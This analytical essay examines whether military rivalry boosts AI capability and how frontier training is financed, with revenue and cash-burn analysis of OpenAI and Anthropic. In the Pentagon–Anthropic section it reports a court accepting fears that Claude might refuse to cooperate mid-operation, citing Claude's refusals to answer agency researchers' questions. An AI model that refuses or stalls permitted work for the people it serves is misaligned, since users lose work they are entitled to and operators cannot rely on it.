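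AI has nevertheless become part of military operations. Sullivan cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude when they began operations in Iran in February 2026. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays Al Jazeera's reporting that they had also used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a model only summarised intelligence for a planner or selected a person to kill.

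Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows how much AI can change the scale of a war. According to Sullivan, systems called Lavender and Habsora helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 700 times as many. Nobody outside the military can check how accurate the systems were. Sullivan adds that even perfectly accurate systems could lead to many more civilian deaths without any single strike breaking the law, because the law weighs civilian harm one strike at a time and a much longer list of lawful targets allows many more strikes.

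In Ukraine, some drones use image recognition to stay on a target after jamming cuts their link to the pilot. Brave1, a government-backed organisation, invites foreign arms companies to test their products at the front. Its head says the companies get feedback "almost instantly" and don't have to wait months for permits.

This is the strongest evidence in this area that rivalry can raise capability as well as adoption. In a war, people accept far more dangerous tests than they would for a self-driving car, so a developer can try something, see it fail and try again within days. AI still learns from use, as Narayanan says it must, but it can learn much faster than in civilian use.

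Companies can learn some things from war more easily than others. A drone's maker can usually find out whether the drone hit something, but may never learn whether the people it hit were the right target. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of the incidents that harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Much of what companies learn at the front is also specific to weapons, and probably does little to make a language model better at law or research.

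Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Rodriguez that he expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, because software already works at machine speed and doesn't depend on physical logistics. The skills AI learned in attacking and defending computers would also carry over to other programming more easily than skills from other military uses.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

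The January memo required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, which already had a Pentagon contract, didn't allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In February, it refused Hegseth's demand to lift these restrictions. On 27 February, the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. The reported use of Claude in Iran followed within 24 hours.

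In March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. It could now stop its own staff from using Anthropic's products and stop its contractors from using them in military work. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). It lost the second on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the cases involve different laws, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the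 Washington case covers a risk from "any person", which the court took to include a supplier with no hostile intent.

The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that this could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that Anthropic had resolved the refusals by then. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided two days later,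 when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon enforced its position by banning one of the best available models, soon after announcing that it had to have the latest ones. In the short run, the ban reduced what its staff and contractors could use. The forecasters could still take the dispute as a sign that a military in a hurry won't let a supplier's scruples restrain it. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect the court's main worry, that a tool might behave unpredictably when lives depend on it, to slow adoption in any high-stakes field.

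### Has rivalry loosened the rules on developers?

American officials often cite rivalry as a reason not to restrain AI companies. The January memo quotes an executive order that commits the United States to "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance", and ties its aims to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. When AI executives and others called for a slowdown in 2026, the Pentagon's top AI official answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham.

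The government has removed at least one rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The larger effect since then has been that the federal government hasn't added new rules. State laws in California and New York still apply to developers regardless of what China does.

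Rivalry may not be the main cause even of this. Trump has also dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and someone who believes that would see little need for rules even without a rival. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that talk of an arms race is used to justify policies that boost the technology industry and to "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military AI.

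Rivalry also leads governments to impose restrictions. The United States limits exports of advanced chips, which makes it harder for rivals to train large models. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called this the kind of "modest" intervention that countries routinely use to protect a lead, but they think it is far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A country that wants nuclear weapons has to obtain enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they say rival states can match the best models "within months".

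If they are right about the lag, it explains some of the pressure on companies. A developer that stops for two weeks, as OpenAI did with part of its training, risks little, but one that stops for a year could fall behind. The same lag makes a lead in capability less valuable to a country, because its rivals will soon have something similar. The forecasters' answer depends on AI speeding up AI research. If it does, a lead of a few months could grow before anyone catches up.

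### Public money

Governments could also raise AI capability by funding its development, as they did with nuclear weapons and the Moon landing. So far, known military spending on frontier models is small compared with private investment. The 2025 contracts are worth at most $800 million, which is 2% of the $40 billion OpenAI raised in March of that year. Scharre estimates that AI accounts for about 1% of the American defence budget. That would be roughly $10 billion a year if the budget is about a trillion dollars, and AI companies would receive only part of it.

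In its memo, the Pentagon plans to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" already going into AI and to buy models that the companies have built for everyone, which doesn't suggest that it expects to lead. It does promise more spending on computing power, and the memo's classified annexes may contain larger commitments. But the exclusion of Anthropic is some evidence that the leading companies depend little on military customers. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

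The military could offer companies data as well as money. The memo claims the military has records from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate", and it lets the Pentagon's AI office order their release to cleared users. Companies might learn things from these records that they couldn't learn from the internet. It is uncertain how much this would help a general model, since secrecy rules would presumably keep much of what the model learned out of commercial products.

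### A race to adopt

Scharre has long objected to the phrase "arms race". A piece published by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, argued that the phrase "fails to match reality", although countries were clearly competing to develop and use military AI. He now calls the US-China contest an "adoption competition", which favours the country whose organisations are better at putting the technology to use.

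Narayanan and Kapoor's essay draws on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which argues that a country gains lasting power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through its whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools across a wide range of industries. On this view, a government that wants to win should care about adoption in hospitals and factories as well as research in laboratories.

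Ding's examples can't rule out the forecasters' scenario, because they unfolded over decades and none of the technologies could speed up its own development as much as the forecasters expect of AI. But if rivals can copy each advance within months, most of the advantage will come from adoption.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) helps explain why armies adopt some technologies quickly and others slowly. He argues that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Few navies built aircraft carriers, which were expensive and required extensive reorganisation. A chatbot costs each unit little and leaves its command structure alone, so two million people could start using one within a year. AI that helps run a battle needs shared data, new training, and commanders who know when to distrust it, and the Pentagon has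 made much slower progress on these.

Rivalry has so far increased AI adoption, especially in military offices and on a few battlefields where people tolerate failures they wouldn't accept at home. Its effect on the capability of the best general models is much harder to find. Companies built those models with private money, mainly for civilian customers, and the Pentagon began using them on a large scale only afterwards. Rivalry may still raise capability by making governments and companies less willing to slow down, but only if someone keeps paying for training.

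## Who pays for frontier training if adoption is slow?

An AI lab that could train its models without outside users would still have to pay for the computers. Customers pay only for what they use, so if use spreads slowly while each new model costs much more to train than the last, revenue will fall behind training costs. Someone other than customers will then have to cover the difference, or training will slow down.

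Training is getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and the cost of training them about 2.4-fold. Anthropic's spending has recently grown faster than that. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier.

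### How much product is enough?

Cotra thinks revenue doesn't have to keep up with training costs. She told Narayanan that AI companies are after a "grand prize", an AI general enough to invent technologies it couldn't have been trained on because the data doesn't exist yet. She thinks this is why they put relatively little effort into products, doing "just enough to keep investors excited for the next round". On this view, modest revenue can support a lot of training, because investors are paying for the prize and treat sales as a sign of progress.

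Narayanan agreed that this was the strategy, and told Cotra he had seen executives state it openly. But he disagreed about how much product work the minimum had turned out to involve. In their later guide in AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor point to OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers", who work with customers such as John Deere, and directly with farmers, on services such as personalised advice about pesticides. This seems like more work than a company would need to do if its product were meant mainly to impress investors.

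The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people may be how much they will pay for it, and says this amount is growing unusually fast by historical standards. Revenue therefore matters to both sides, though for different reasons.

Anthropic's accounts give some support to both Cotra and Narayanan. At most 27% of the computing it paid for in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, even though the company says customers wanted more than it could supply. It probably gave up short-run earnings to train more, as Cotra expects these companies to do. But Narayanan would not consider its spending on partners and marketing minimal. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of every dollar of revenue, more than the 15 cents it cost to run the models for customers, and sales and marketing costs had risen sixteenfold in a year.

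### OpenAI's account

A simple account shows where a laboratory's money has to come from each year:

spending = revenue + new capital + money from a parent's other businesses + savings used up

"Cash burn" is roughly the spending that revenue doesn't cover. OpenAI has no profitable parent company to draw on, so it has to cover its burn with money from investors, lenders or savings.

OpenAI is private, and nearly all of its figures come from unnamed people or from presentations to investors. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue of $105 billion. Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) gives expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026. Revenue plus cash burn roughly equals spending.

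| OpenAI (billions of dollars) | 2026, expected | 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35 | 105 |
| Cash burn | 45 | 40 |
| Implied spending | 80 | 145 |
| Share that customers pay | 44% | 72% |

The 2027 column deserves caution because the 2026 forecast was so far off. OpenAI had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, but The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the figure roughly 80% higher. Revenue came in 16%, or about $5 billion, above the earlier estimate, so spending must have exceeded the plan by about $25 billion, leaving investors far more to fund than expected.

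PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion, while its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure that Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) quotes from the Financial Times.

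In October, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue much higher, near $70 billion. This can only be a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, and it is hard to reconcile with revenue of $10 billion in a quarter. If revenue grew steadily through the summer at the reported pace, September's would have been about $3.8 billion, a run rate of $45 billion. The higher figure may include signed contracts that customers hadn't yet paid for, or it may be wrong.

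Investors have so far covered the gap easily. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that early in the year Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. OpenAI's funding round reached $122 billion by March, and the company reportedly still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

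OpenAI's longer-term plans depend much more on customers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes an investor presentation that raised planned computing spending by $256 billion in five months, to $856 billion, and projected a total cash burn of $278 billion. If the two totals cover the same years, customers would have to pay for at least $578 billion of computing, plus staff.

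### If revenue doubles, or stops growing

Suppose OpenAI starts 2027 with $100 billion and raises nothing more. That is about what it would have after adding its autumn funding and subtracting a quarter's burn. If revenue multiplies by *r* each year and spending by *g*, the money left after *n* years is

100 + the sum, for *t* = 1 to *n*, of (35 × *r*^*t* − 80 × *g*^*t*)

in billions of dollars. The table shows when it would run out, assuming the company spends evenly through each year.

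| | Spending stays flat | Spending grows by half | Spending doubles | Spending triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue stalls | March 2029 | February 2028 | October 2027 | June 2027 |
| Revenue doubles | Never | Never | January 2028 | August 2027 |
| Revenue triples | Never | Never | Never | September 2027 |

These are dates by which spending would have to stop growing. They are not predictions of bankruptcy, since a company can cut its plans long before it runs out of money. The top row is also a little pessimistic, because OpenAI expects $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, already an annual rate of $52 billion.

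Revenue has to grow faster than spending, because when both double, the gap between them doubles too, from $45 billion to $90 billion and then $180 billion. If the company raised another $100 billion, it would run out of money in August 2028 instead of January. New capital therefore gives a company time to increase its revenue, but surprisingly little if spending keeps doubling.

OpenAI's forecast, with revenue tripling and spending rising by about 80%, is in the safe part of the table. But if revenue only doubled in 2027 and spending went ahead as planned, the company would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion and have about $25 billion left at the end of the year. Slow adoption could therefore hurt OpenAI quite soon, even if its revenue were still growing much faster than most companies' revenue does.

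### Anthropic's customers replace its investors

Anthropic's history shows how a laboratory can move from one source of money to the other. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its annual revenue and operating losses. The two add up to its operating costs, and dividing revenue by that total gives the share that customers covered.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
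|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |

In 2024 Anthropic looked much like the companies Cotra described. It had little to sell, and investors covered almost nine tenths of its costs. By 2026 customers covered nearly all of its costs, even though it was spending far more on research. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

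The prospectus also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this is an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Some investors hold notes that they can exchange for shares, and the charge reflects how much the notes rose in value as the company did. The business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used.

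In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half, but its computing bill grew by more than three quarters, to $9.9 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Anthropic mainly blamed on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

Anthropic also has contracts for future purchases worth up to $807 billion, some of which run into the mid-2030s, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the computers.

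If revenue stalled at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would have about $55 billion left after partner fees and marketing at the earlier rate. That is $48 billion a year less than those five deals cost, before paying any staff. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and investments in June and has since raised $79.4 billion from its share sale, enough to cover the shortfall for a little over four years. It can also cancel the most expensive deal, for Nvidia chips from SpaceX at about $37 billion a year, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That would reduce the shortfall to about $11 billion a year. Anthropic could probably survive a long stall in adoption, but it couldn't keep increasing its research budget fivefold a year.

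### A few customers who use a lot

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The share of American firms using AI rose far less over a similar period. Anthropic charges most customers by use, so its revenue can rise sharply without AI spreading to many more firms.

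Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $8 billion in nine months. About 250 spent at least $10 million each in the year to September. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even after counting those who left. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold, so around two thirds of it probably came from existing customers. This estimate is rough because the two measures may not cover the same customers and months.

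The share that comes from programming is harder to estimate. Hindustan Times attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year and Anthropic's share of the market for coding in large firms at 54%. That $2.5 billion would be about 5% of Anthropic's revenue at the second quarter's pace, but the figure may predate much of the year's growth, and it excludes programmers who use Claude through other companies' products. PitchBook warns that Anthropic would be exposed if large firms stopped increasing their spending on coding.

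Some of the heaviest users are not reputable firms with long approval processes. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. At the low end, that is more than $1.6 billion in nine months.

Heavy use by a small share of workers could in principle pay for a lot of training. By late August, OpenAI's median researcher was using about $600 worth of agents a day, or $150,000 over 250 working days. A million people working like that would spend $150 billion a year, more than OpenAI expects to earn in 2027. Most employers wouldn't pay nearly that much, and a laboratory's own researchers don't pay for their use themselves. But a million people is a tiny share of the world's workers, so a company could fund very large training runs while most firms had barely changed how they work.

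The argument from money is weakest here, because slow adoption across the economy limits revenue only if early adopters also stop buying more. Anthropic's early adopters have kept buying more, and for most of this period the company has been short of computers rather than customers.

### Profits from elsewhere

Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from advertising, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to buy a model. They can also use AI in products that billions of people already have. But the cost has become large even for them. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest-ever sale of shares. Once a company asks for that much, its shareholders will want to know what the AI will earn.

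DeepSeek's parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its early research, so DeepSeek did not at first need customers or outside investors. By October 2026, however, Nairametrics reported that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. A successful hedge fund can evidently pay for a laboratory to reach the frontier, or come near it, but may not be able to pay to keep it there.

Elon Musk's xAI gained the backing of a company with other lines of business by merging with SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in a public share offering in June. SpaceX also earns money by renting Nvidia chips to Anthropic, so Anthropic's spending on training helps pay for xAI's.

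The suppliers have also become investors. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and both they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three companies' cloud marketplaces. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* describes an agreement under which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers would buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares when it went public.

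When Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, part of the investment returns to Nvidia as sales. Nvidia is still helping to pay for training, because it has given up chips in exchange for a share of OpenAI. But it will keep doing this only while it expects someone to want its chips later, so funding from suppliers also depends partly on adoption.

Debt spreads the cost over more years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. SpaceX has a similar $40 billion arrangement with the investment firm Apollo. Leasing lets a laboratory use chips long before it could afford to buy them, but it must pay the rent whether or not it finds customers.

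### How patient are investors?

OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 was a good test of Cotra's view that investors will keep paying while the prize looks close. The company had released a model that scored close to the maximum on some of the hardest mathematics tests, and it sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early November it had secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and cut its target to $15–20 billion. Tom's Hardware France, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI pressed existing investors hard to put in more and might still fall short.

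A change in government policy or investor sentiment can cut off money for training even when customers are buying more than ever. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that investors worried about how much companies were spending on data centres, and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. Share prices across the AI sector had already fallen sharply.

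Two weeks later, in the same nervous markets, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June before its underwriters bought extra shares. Investors paid $83 a share, above the proposed range of $70 to $78, and the price rose by over a third on the first day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own portion of the proceeds at about $79.4 billion.

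Anthropic had $17 billion of quarterly revenue and almost no operating loss, while OpenAI had $10 billion and lost more than it earned. An investor Moran quotes thinks the industry is moving away from buying "compute at any cost". This favours Narayanan's side of the argument about minimum products, though comparing two companies can't show how much the revenue mattered. OpenAI was also asking private investors to wait until 2027 for a chance to sell their shares on the market.

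Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to make it prioritize products over research. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the board. The company is free to spend the $79.4 billion on training that isn't aimed at a product. Shareholders can still refuse to buy more shares, so the founders have this freedom only until the money runs out.

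A shortage of capital would slow training less than the fall in spending suggests. The Information reported in December that some Nvidia servers were going unsold and that rental prices were falling. If investors retreat, a laboratory that still has cash can buy more computing per dollar. Laboratories could also concentrate on improving their algorithms, or give up some revenue by moving chips from serving customers to training.

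### Can this go on until 2030?

The supply of chips and electricity would limit training even if money were unlimited. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. Anthropic already faces a version of this problem, because it has to buy computing 12 to 18 months ahead and pays extra when it underestimates its needs.

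Money may become the tighter limit by then. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 comes to an annual rate of about $12 billion. If that rose fivefold every year, it would reach over $7 trillion in 2030, which no company could pay. If it rose 2.4-fold every year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the cost of training, it would reach about $400 billion. A company might conceivably afford this, but only with revenue several times that of any laboratory today.

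Anthropic's revenue could reach that level with one more year of growth like the last, which would take it from $68 billion a year to almost $900 billion. But the existing customers who drove that growth would have to increase their spending ninefold again. Software teams and a few large buyers were enough to raise revenue to its present level, but they are much less likely to be enough for the next tenfold increase. How fast ordinary firms adopt AI could therefore start to matter for training within two or three years. If those firms are as slow as Narayanan expects, and investors won't cover the difference, spending on training will have to grow more slowly late in the decade.
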